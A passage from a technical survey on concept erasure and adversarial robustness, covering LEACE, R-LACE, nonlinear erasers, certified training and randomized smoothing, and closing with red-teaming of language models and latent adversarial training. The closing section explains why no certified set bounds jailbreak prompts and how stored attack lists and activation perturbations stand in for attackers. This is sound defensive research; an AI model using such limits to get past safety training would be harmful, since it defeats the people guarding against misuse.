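The logistic loss is convex in $P$ and the eraser maximizes it, so the relaxed game is not convex-concave, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose the first of two coordinates perfectly separates two equally common classes and the second carries no information about them. Deleting the first leaves the best probe with a loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$, and deleting the second leaves it with a loss of 0. The matrix halfway between these two projections halves both coordinates. The probe can double its weights to compensate, so its loss is 0, whereas concavity would require at least 0.35.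 *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes the general point that a refitted probe can recover every linear score after an edit that shrinks directions without removing any.

R-LACE is thus not guaranteed to find the equilibrium, and its objective didn't converge smoothly in the experiments. On word vectors, it ran for 50,000 iterations. It worked because Ravfogel and colleagues tested the eraser as it trained. After every 1,000 batches, they froze it and trained a probe to convergence, and at the end they kept the eraser that had left the probe with the highest loss.

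They also tried it on biographies represented by the language model BERT. The table compares it with INLP, an older method that trains a probe, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats:

| Edit | Gender accuracy of a new linear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
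| Always guessing the most common class | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Deleting one well-chosen direction out of 300 was enough. A more conventional adversarial method, which fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while misleading an adversary that predicted gender, failed completely. The adversary's accuracy fell below 55% during training, which people commonly take as success, but new probes then recovered gender more than 99% of the time.

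### Why zero covariance is enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) made the adversarial training unnecessary in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the representation has zero covariance with the label.

Let $p$ be the share of examples with $z=1$, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average representations of the two classes. The covariance is

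$$c=\mathbb E[xz]-p\,\mathbb E[x]=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

so it is zero exactly when the class averages agree.

Suppose the class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are equal. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss from always giving its average output for that class. A linear probe's average outputs for the two classes are $b+w\cdot\mu_1$ and $b+w\cdot\mu_0$. These are equal, so always guessing that value does at least as well as the probe.

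Now suppose they differ. A logistic probe that starts at the best constant guess has $w=0$ and $\sigma(b)=p$. The gradient of its average loss with respect to $w$ is then $\mathbb E[(p-z)x]=-c$. Moving $w$ slightly in the direction of $c$ therefore lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess.

An edit $x\mapsto Px$ changes the covariance from $c$ to $Pc$, so erasing the concept only requires $Pc=0$. On centered data, the projection that Ravfogel and colleagues derived for regression already satisfies this condition, so it would also have stopped logistic probes without adversarial training.

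### The smallest edit

Many matrices satisfy $Pc=0$, including the one that sets everything to zero. LEACE picks the edit that moves the representations least, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mathbb E[x])$$

Read from the right, the formula first subtracts the average representation. The matrix $W$ then *whitens* the data, making all directions uncorrelated with equal variance. The projection $\Pi$ keeps only the part that covaries with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from $x$ removes that part and leaves the average unchanged.

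With a yes-or-no label, the formula is simpler. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations and is invertible, then

$$r(x)=x-c\;\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb E[x])}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

The vector $\Sigma^{-1}c$ holds the weights of the best least-squares probe for the label. LEACE therefore moves the representation back along the difference between the class means, in proportion to that probe's prediction. The denominator scales the move so that the edited representation has exactly zero covariance with the label.

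No smaller linear edit works. A linear edit subtracts $M(x-\mathbb E[x])$ from $x$, and it removes the concept only if $Mc=c$. If $m_i$ is row $i$ of $M$, the mean squared change in coordinate $i$ is $m_i^{\top}\Sigma m_i$, and the constraint is $m_i\cdot c=c_i$. The minimum is at $m_i=c_i\,\Sigma^{-1}c/(c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c)$, which is the formula above. Each coordinate is a separate problem, so the same edit is best even if some coordinates matter more than others.

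Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates. The first coordinate and the label are each 1 or −1, chosen independently at random, and the second coordinate is their sum.

| Label | Original | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

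Both edits erase the label, but the average squared change is 2 for the projection and 1 for LEACE. The projection discards the second coordinate, while LEACE reconstructs as much of it as possible from the first. Against linear probes, LEACE is therefore an exact reformulation of the game, and it also selects the optimal eraser with the smallest average squared change.

The covariance is exactly zero only on the data used to fit the eraser. A fair test needs separate data for fitting the eraser, training the probe and measuring the probe's accuracy. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* tests LEACE this way.

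### Cost and damage

On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced gender probes to chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close to chance but took about 100 times as long. After the LEACE edit, accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also measured the gap in how often a profession classifier is correct for women and men in the same profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the edited representations.

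The theorem allows this because equal averages overall don't imply equal averages within each profession. If women score higher than men on some coordinate among nurses and lower among surgeons, the differences can cancel in the total. Erasure can also harm the task. Pont and Garth (2026) point out in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* that a representation may encode the unwanted concept and the task through shared information, so that removing one weakens the other. When they disentangled the two before applying existing erasers, accuracy on the worst-served group rose by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

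LEACE needs only averages and covariances, so a developer can also apply it at every layer of a large model. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so the developer has to fit the layers in order. Belrose and colleagues used this procedure to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models, and measured the prediction loss in bits per byte of text:

| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
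|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an orthogonal projection | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

LEACE did much less damage than the orthogonal projection. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. That seems right for LLaMA, but the edited Pythia model did worse than a predictor that ignores context, so some of its loss probably comes from the editing. In some models, LEACE made the activations grow without limit, so the team had to blend it with an orthogonal projection. The blend still blocks linear probes, because any average of two matrices with $Pc=0$ has the same property.

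*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies LEACE to protect a chosen task. It also requires the edit to leave the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged, and it keeps the guarantee against linear probes.

### Four points on a line

The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear probes. Suppose each representation is a single number, with class one's points at −1 and 1 and both of class zero's points at 0. Both classes average 0, so the covariance between the representation and the label is zero and LEACE changes nothing. A trained logistic probe gives every point a probability of one half. But a nonlinear probe can recover the label exactly by squaring the number, which gives 1 for class one and 0 for class zero.

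Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers the loss, not the accuracy. Assigning everything above ½ to class one gets three of the four points right. Training with a convex loss doesn't find this rule, but a direct search for the most accurate threshold would.

Real representations have the same weakness. After R-LACE reduced linear probes on word vectors to chance accuracy, two nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender more than 90% of the time. This matters most if the edited vectors go into further nonlinear layers. Some networks, however, may use a concept mostly in linear form. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) concludes this about syntax in small translation and parsing models, based on how the models behaved after LEACE removed it.

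### Erasing in a larger space

A nonlinear probe can still recover the concept after we add nonlinear features and erase linearly among those. In the four-point example, replace $x$ with the pair $(x,x^2)$. The class averages are now $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and LEACE sets the second feature to ½ for every point. No linear probe on the pair works any more, but the first feature is unchanged, so a probe can square it to recover the label.

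*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tested this remedy with kernels, which represent very large or infinite lists of features. The researchers played the R-LACE game among those features, then trained a network to carry the edit back to the original vectors. Average accuracy at predicting gender fell from above 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel, when the attacker used the same kernel and settings as the eraser. The protection mostly failed against other attackers. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender 97% of the time whichever kernel the eraser had used. An attacker using a polynomial kernel reached 98% after erasure with a polynomial kernel that had different settings.

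*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains the failure in the way the four points suggest. Erasing linearly among kernel features stops only probes that are linear in those features. The paper's method instead computes the kernel features *after* the edit. It minimizes the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between features of the edited representation and features of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the HSIC is a multiple of the squared kernel distance between the two classes, the same kind of distance that replaced the discriminator in imitation. With a suitable kernel, the HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent, in which case no probe of any kind can recover the concept.

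Using HSIC removes the adversary, but the eraser is now a neural network and its training problem is non-convex. Akbari and colleagues train a series of erasers, each starting from the output of the last. Several nonlinear probes scored close to chance on the erased representations, compared with 8 to 14 points above chance for the best earlier methods. This is good evidence that the concept was removed, but the theorem applies only when HSIC is exactly zero on the whole population.

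*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) derives erasers for quadratic probes, a modest extension of linear ones. It reports that all of these erasers could make features easier to learn, whereas LEACE reliably made them harder to learn. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. A representation could in principle hold the concept in encrypted form.

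### How much has to go

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine the HSIC penalty with a second network trained to rebuild the original representation from the erased one plus the concept label. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept, no probe can recover the concept and no other information is lost. Training doesn't reach these conditions exactly, but it improves on earlier results. When gender accuracy on BERT biographies was about 56%, close to chance, profession accuracy was about 74%. The method of Akbari and colleagues had a profession accuracy of 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

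The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, but profession is not independent of gender. Suppose half of all people are nurses and half are surgeons, and 90% of the nurses but only 10% of the surgeons are women. A predictor that is independent of gender must predict "nurse" equally often for women and men, which limits its accuracy to 60% whatever eraser is used. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies such limits in general and constructs a perfect eraser, but this eraser requires knowing the distribution of the representations, and the representations must take finitely many values.

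## Attacks within a known set: penalties, duals and certificates

Concept erasure has an exact solution against linear probes, but mostly approximations against nonlinear ones. The same divide appears when an adversary can change a model's inputs by a limited amount. A penalty on the weights exactly replaces the adversary for a linear model, but computing the exact worst case for a deep network usually takes too much computation, so developers bound it.

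### The worst attack on a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and predicts class 1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. If $y$ is the correct class, the *margin* $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is right. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The coordinates contribute separately to the score, so the worst attack moves each of them by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

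$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

With weights $(2,-1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attack lowers the margin by $0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$. If $b=0$, the input $(0.5,\,0.8)$ from class 1 has a margin of 0.2. The attack moves it to $(0.4,\,0.9)$, where the margin is −0.1 and the prediction is wrong.

A different limit on the attack gives a different penalty. If the Euclidean length of $\delta$ is at most 0.1, the margin falls by $0.1\times\sqrt5\approx0.22$. In general it falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where the *dual norm* $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over all attacks of size 1.

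The penalty is subtracted from the margin inside the loss. If $\ell(m)$ is the loss at margin $m$, the worst-case loss is $\ell(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*)$, which generally differs from $\ell(m)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Most known equivalences with ordinary regularization depend on the conditions under which these two expressions are equal.

### Where the match with regularized regression ends

For linear regression with squared error, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, start from the worst-case loss on one example,

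$$\big(|y-x\cdot\beta|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

where $\beta$ holds the weights and $\delta$ is now the largest allowed attack. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\delta$, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, as in the *lasso*, which adds $\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$ to the squared error. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the expression resembles *ridge regression*, which adds $\lambda\sum_i\beta_i^2$. But squaring also produces a cross term, $2\delta\,|y-x\cdot\beta|\,\|\beta\|_*$, so the penalty is stronger on examples that the model fits badly.

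When there are more examples than weights and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, adversarial training can give the same solution as the lasso or ridge regression for a suitable $\delta$. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the lasso and the matching adversarial training gave almost indistinguishable weights.

The match breaks down when the model can fit its data perfectly. Take a single example with $x=1$ and $y=1$, and a single weight:

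| Attack size $\delta$ or penalty $\lambda$ | Adversarial training | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The two regularizers shrink the weight gradually, while adversarial training doesn't change it until $\delta$ reaches 1 and then sets it to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that, with more weights than examples, adversarial training gives the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm for every $\delta$ up to a threshold computable from the data, so increasing $\delta$ below that threshold doesn't change the model.

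The norm also has to match the attack. A perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm can be vulnerable to an attacker who changes every coordinate slightly, and the bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of coordinates.

### The adversary behind a support vector machine

A *support vector machine* (SVM) is a linear classifier that minimizes the total *hinge loss* plus a penalty on the weights. The hinge loss of an example with margin $m$ is $\max(0,\,1-m)$. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that training with the penalty $c\|w\|_*$ is exactly equivalent to training without a penalty against an adversary who may move the training examples by a total distance of up to $c$.

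The proof starts from the fact that moving one example by a distance $d$ raises its hinge loss by at most $d\|w\|_*$, so the whole budget $c$ can add at most $c\|w\|_*$. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, every linear classifier gets at least one example wrong. The hinge loss on that example is already rising at its full rate, so the adversary reaches the maximum by using the entire budget on it.

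On separable data, the penalty is only an upper bound on the loss an adversary can add. Suppose there is a positive example at 3 and a negative example at −3, with $w=1$ and $b=0$. Both margins are 3, and an adversary with a budget of 1 can't lower either below 2. The hinge loss therefore stays at zero, but the penalty still adds 1.

The shared budget also differs from the usual attack on a deployed system, in which every input can move by $\varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative because they let the worst disturbance affect every example at once. That criticism is reasonable for measurement noise, but a deliberate attacker can cause the worst disturbance on every example. A total budget of $n\varepsilon$ over $n$ examples allows each one to move by $\varepsilon$, so the average hinge loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is a certificate against separate attacks,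 whether or not the data are separable.

### Reweighting the data within a KL ball

*Distributionally robust optimization* lets the adversary choose the data distribution, as in the robust versions of DPO. There the adversary paid a price $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence, and the worst case was $\tau\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell/\tau}]$, where $\ell$ is the loss on an example. A KL ball sets a limit instead of a price: the adversary may pick any distribution $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$, where $P$ is the training distribution. Within the ball the payment would be at most $\tau\rho$, so adding that amount back gives a bound for every $\tau>0$:

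$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \tau\rho+\tau\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]$$

The adversary's best response to the penalty weights each example in proportion to $P\,e^{\ell/\tau}$. The two sides are equal when this response lies on the edge of the ball, so training minimizes the right-hand side over the model and $\tau$ together.

Suppose 10% of the examples have a loss of 1, the rest have a loss of 0, and $\rho=0.1$:

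| $\tau$ | Weight on the hard examples | Bound on the worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.297 |
| 0.88 | 26% | 0.257 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.326 |

The ordinary average loss is 0.1 and the true worst case is 0.257. The bound equals the true worst case at $\tau\approx0.88$, where each hard example counts about 3.1 times as much as an easy one.

Estimating the logarithm from a small batch underestimates the bound on average. In this example, 43% of batches of eight contain no hard example, and each of those batches gives a bound of only 0.09.

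A KL ball also excludes the attacks on inputs discussed above. An example that has probability zero under $P$ must have probability zero under $Q$, or the divergence is infinite. The adversary can therefore give more weight to some photographs in the training set, but it can't change their pixels.

### Moving the data within a Wasserstein ball

A *Wasserstein ball* allows such changes. It contains every distribution that one can make from $P$ by moving examples at a limited average cost. Let the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$ be $\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2$, with a limit of $\rho$ on the average. Under mild conditions, the dual is

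$$\max_Q\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\ \ell(x')-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x'-x\|^2\Big]\Big\}$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound however the adversary moves the data. The average loss equals the average of (loss minus $\lambda$ times cost) plus $\lambda$ times the average cost. The inner maximum bounds the first term, and $\lambda\rho$ bounds the second.

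The remaining maximization involves one example at a time and may be easy. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the loss curves upward by at most $L$ in any direction. The penalty term curves downward by $\lambda$. When $\lambda>L$, the maximization problem is therefore strictly concave, and gradient steps can find its single peak.

For example, let $\ell(x)=x^2$, so that $L=2$, and start from $x=1$. With $\lambda=4$, the inner objective is $x'^2-2(x'-1)^2$, which has a maximum of 2 at $x'=2$. If $\rho=\tfrac12$, the bound is $4\times\tfrac12+2=4$, which equals the loss at $x'=2$. With $\lambda=1$, the inner objective grows without limit, so the bound is infinite.

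Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use this penalized form to train neural networks. For smooth losses, they prove that it gives moderate robustness with little extra computation. The robustness is only moderate because the penalty keeps attacks small. At the peak of the inner problem, the gradient of the loss equals $\lambda(x'-x)$, so if the gradient is never longer than $G$, no example moves farther than $G/\lambda$, which is less than $G/L$ whenever $\lambda>L$. Larger attacks may require a smaller $\lambda$, and the inner problem may then have many peaks. The smoothness condition also excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump when a neuron turns on.

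The radius limits the average cost, not how far each input moves. An adversary could move 1% of the inputs by a distance $10d$ at the same average cost as moving all of them by $d$.

If movement is measured by distance instead of squared distance, the inner problem can become unnecessary. Suppose the loss never changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance. At $\lambda=K$, the penalty for moving an example is at least as large as the increase in loss, so the inner maximum is the original loss. The worst case is then at most the average loss plus $K\rho$. For a linear classifier with hinge loss, $K$ is $\|w\|_*$, which gives the SVM objective again. For a deep network, finding a small valid $K$ is hard.

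### Bounds for deep networks

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exactly checking whether any allowed attack changes a ReLU network's prediction is NP-complete. In practice, adversarial training therefore uses gradient steps to look for a bad input and trains on whatever it finds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that this minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the search may miss the worst input. *Certified training* instead minimizes an upper bound on that loss.

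The simplest upper bound comes from *interval bound propagation*, which computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, layer by layer. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$. Their ranges are 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.8 to 1.2. If the output is twice the first minus the second, the interval bound puts it between 0.6 and 1.4. The output is always exactly 1, because the two neurons rise and fall together, but the method treats their ranges as independent. The resulting error usually grows with depth.

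A *convex relaxation* keeps some of these links. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, enclose all the outputs that an attacker can reach in a larger convex set. If the prediction is the same throughout the larger set, no allowed attack can change it. To build such a set, suppose a ReLU neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$. The relaxation lets its output $h$ be any number that satisfies

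$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

If $z$ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, for instance, the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.15 at $z=0.1$, where the true output is 0.1. All the constraints are linear, so a linear program finds the worst output in the larger set. As with the pushes on the robot's hip and foot, any solution to the dual gives a valid bound, and training can lower that bound directly. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are always on, so the relaxation gives the exact answer.

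Another certificate comes from a limit on the whole network's sensitivity. A network has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if its vector of scores never moves farther than $L$ times the distance its input moves. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by $M$. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other by $M/2$ each, which moves the vector by $M/\sqrt2$. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the prediction therefore can't change within a Euclidean distance of

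$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$, but often a huge one. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give about a million. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to produce large margins, which requires no attacker. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but its prediction could be changed within a distance of about 0.07, while the constrained network's prediction was certified not to change within about 0.24. A large margin is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known.

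*Randomized smoothing* works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy is assigned that class, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ convert a probability to a number of standard deviations. Moving the input by a distance $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $r/\sigma$. The class keeps its majority until $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ reaches zero, so the certified distance is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, this distance is about 0.64.

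$p$ can only be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 100 noisy copies all get the same class, $p$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a distance of $1.5\sigma$. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the distance rises to $3.8\sigma$. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 copies each took more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The certificate covers only the majority vote, so a deployed system also has to classify noisy copies of every input.

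A *gradient penalty* takes much less computation but gives no certificate. It adds $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*$ to the loss, which would be the exact worst-case increase if the loss were linear around the input. Suppose the loss is $\mathrm{ReLU}(100(x-0.05))$ and the input is 0. The gradient and the penalty are both zero there, but an attack of size 0.1 raises the loss to 5. Training can therefore reduce this surrogate by flattening the loss only at the training examples.

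### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. A common attack may change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. *Accuracy under attack* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a set of attacks, usually the standard suite AutoAttack. *Certified accuracy* is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed attack can succeed. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, as *LiST* (2026) points out.

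| Model, attack size 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, adversarial training | 95.8% | 75.0% | not reported |
| Seven-layer network, adversarial training | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Seven-layer network, certified training | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, a Lipschitz network | 54.8% | not reported | 40.4% |

The transformer comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), and Melis and colleagues report the other three. SortNet reached 41.8% with generated training images in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still treats Lipschitz-based methods as the state of the art at this attack size. The best accuracy under attack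 is therefore about 33 percentage points higher than the best certified accuracy.

Much of that gap comes from differences in model size and the amount of data. Between the two seven-layer networks, certified training lowered accuracy under attack by only 5.3 points. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 19.9 points, which may matter more to a user who rarely meets an attacker. However, it narrowed the range in which the true robust accuracy must lie to less than one point, compared with a range of about 0% to 42% for the adversarially trained network.

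The "about 0%" figure is based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds each. If those images are typical, the verifiable share could still be as high as a quarter, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that an attack exists. The true robustness of adversarially trained models is probably much closer to their accuracy under attack. For the certified network, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.9 points, although attacks may be more reliable on a network that is easy to verify.

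The gap shrinks when the attack is smaller or the task is easier. At 2/255, certified training gave 65.1% certified accuracy, while the adversarially trained network got 72.4% under attack. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, the certified network was provably right on 94.0% of images, and the adversarially trained network was right on 93.8% under attack.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest certified results for attacks limited by Euclidean length. Its best CIFAR-10 model certified 81.7% of images at a distance of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Wu and colleagues reached 86.1% accuracy under attack at a larger distance, 0.5 (about 128/255). On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters certified 41.2% at 36/255, and a separately trained one certified 22.4% at a distance of 1.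 Certified accuracy was still rising with model size, so part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may close.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. Brau and colleagues cite a model that reached 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255 after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than $10^{21}$ operations. According to the scaling law fitted in the same work, reaching a plateau near 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations.

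### Why tighter relaxations have trained worse

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) shows that training with loose interval bounds often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter ones. This is surprising because tighter bounds overstate the worst case less, and they certify more examples when applied to an ordinary trained network.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the problem to how the bound changes with the weights, which gives the loss landscape jumps, kinks and high sensitivity to small changes. A jump can arise, for example, in DeepPoly, a relaxation that is usually tighter than intervals. DeepPoly bounds a ReLU neuron from below with a single line, either $h\ge0$ or $h\ge z$, whichever leaves less slack. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 0.99, it uses $h\ge0$ and the neuron's lower bound is 0. If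 a small weight change moves the top of the range to 1.01, it switches to $h\ge z$ and the lower bound drops to −1. The gradient before the switch does not reflect this drop. The paper proposes smoothing the loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights.

Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, and training on them produces a network for which they are fairly tight, but it also constrains the network heavily. Recent methods therefore mix a loss on attacked inputs with a small amount of the interval loss. For perturbations of up to 2/255, pure interval training certified 56.0% of images with an ordinary accuracy of 67.5%, while the mixture used by Melis and colleagues certified 65.1% with an ordinary accuracy of 79.2%. As they lowered the weight of the interval loss on another image dataset, certified accuracy first rose and then collapsed.

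The mixture can fall below the true worst-case loss, so it is only a surrogate for that loss during training. The certificate comes afterward, when a verifier checks the finished network on each image. If that check is sound, the training loss doesn't have to be a bound, which gives developers more freedom in choosing it. These methods still run an attack at every training step, but the attacker is a gradient search rather than a second network.

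At 8/255 the mixture certified only 0.6 points more than pure interval training. Such small differences deserve caution, because *CTBENCH* (2024) found that the claimed advantages of newer methods shrank considerably once the older ones were well tuned.

### What a certificate can miss

A program that computes certificates can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. A common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified distance too large. Rounding errors can have similar effects. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that declared 98.42% of handwritten digits robust, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded more often than that figure allows. Certified models are therefore still worth attacking, since a single success within the certified distance exposes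 a bug.

A valid certificate proves that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model misclassifies a new input, the certificate only guarantees that nearby inputs get the same wrong answer.

A certificate also covers only the stated set of attacks. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a network was certified on 42.5% of images for changes within a Euclidean distance of 108/255, or about 0.42. When the attacker could instead change every color value by up to 8/255, the network's accuracy fell to 21.0%. Each image has 3,072 color values, so such an attack can cover a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about four times the certified one. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness is still far from being able to secure real systems.

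Language models pose two further problems. Standard attention layers, which let each token draw on the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional image networks. Text also needs a different measure of distance, such as the number of edits. One method certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt isn't bound by that limit.

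## Red-teaming language models, where the set of attacks is unknown

A certificate for an image classifier applies to a defined set of changes to the image, such as every change of at most 8 to each color value. Nobody has defined a comparable set of the prompts that might get a language model to help with something harmful.

One obstacle is that prompts are discrete. A gradient shows how the loss would change if a token's *embedding* (the vector that represents it) moved slightly, but there may be no token with the new embedding. The distance between two prompts is also a poor guide to whether both are harmful. Replacing one word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one, and a harmful request stays harmful after a translation that changes every word. The prompts close to a known attack therefore leave out most attacks and include questions that the model should answer.

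There is also no formula for deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful. In image classification, the correct label is known because an attacked photograph of a ship still shows a ship. For a language model, a second model usually classifies answers as harmful or not, so even a perfect worst-case proof would cover only the labels that second model assigns.

Because the set of attacks is unknown, the replacements for a live attacker instead fix in advance a list of prompts, a region of the model's internal activations, a kind of partial answer, or a distribution of inputs.

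### A stored list of attacks

Developers can collect known attacks and train the model to respond safely to each. The inner problem of finding the worst attack is then trivial, since a program can try every prompt on the list. But the list gives only a lower bound on the worst case over all attacks, so the objective is a surrogate.

A random sample supports a stronger claim about average behavior. If a model passes all 3,000 prompts drawn independently from a known distribution and not used in training, its failure rate on that distribution is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. An attacker can still choose prompts that are very rare under that distribution.

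### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A prompt can affect the answer only through the model's *activations*, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) attacks these vectors directly. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at some layer for prompt $x$, and let $g_\theta$ be the rest of the model. Training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

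where $\ell$ is high when the model complies with a harmful request. The activations are continuous, so a few gradient steps can find a damaging $\delta$ without a second language model. The search may also expose a failure whose trigger nobody could have written during training.

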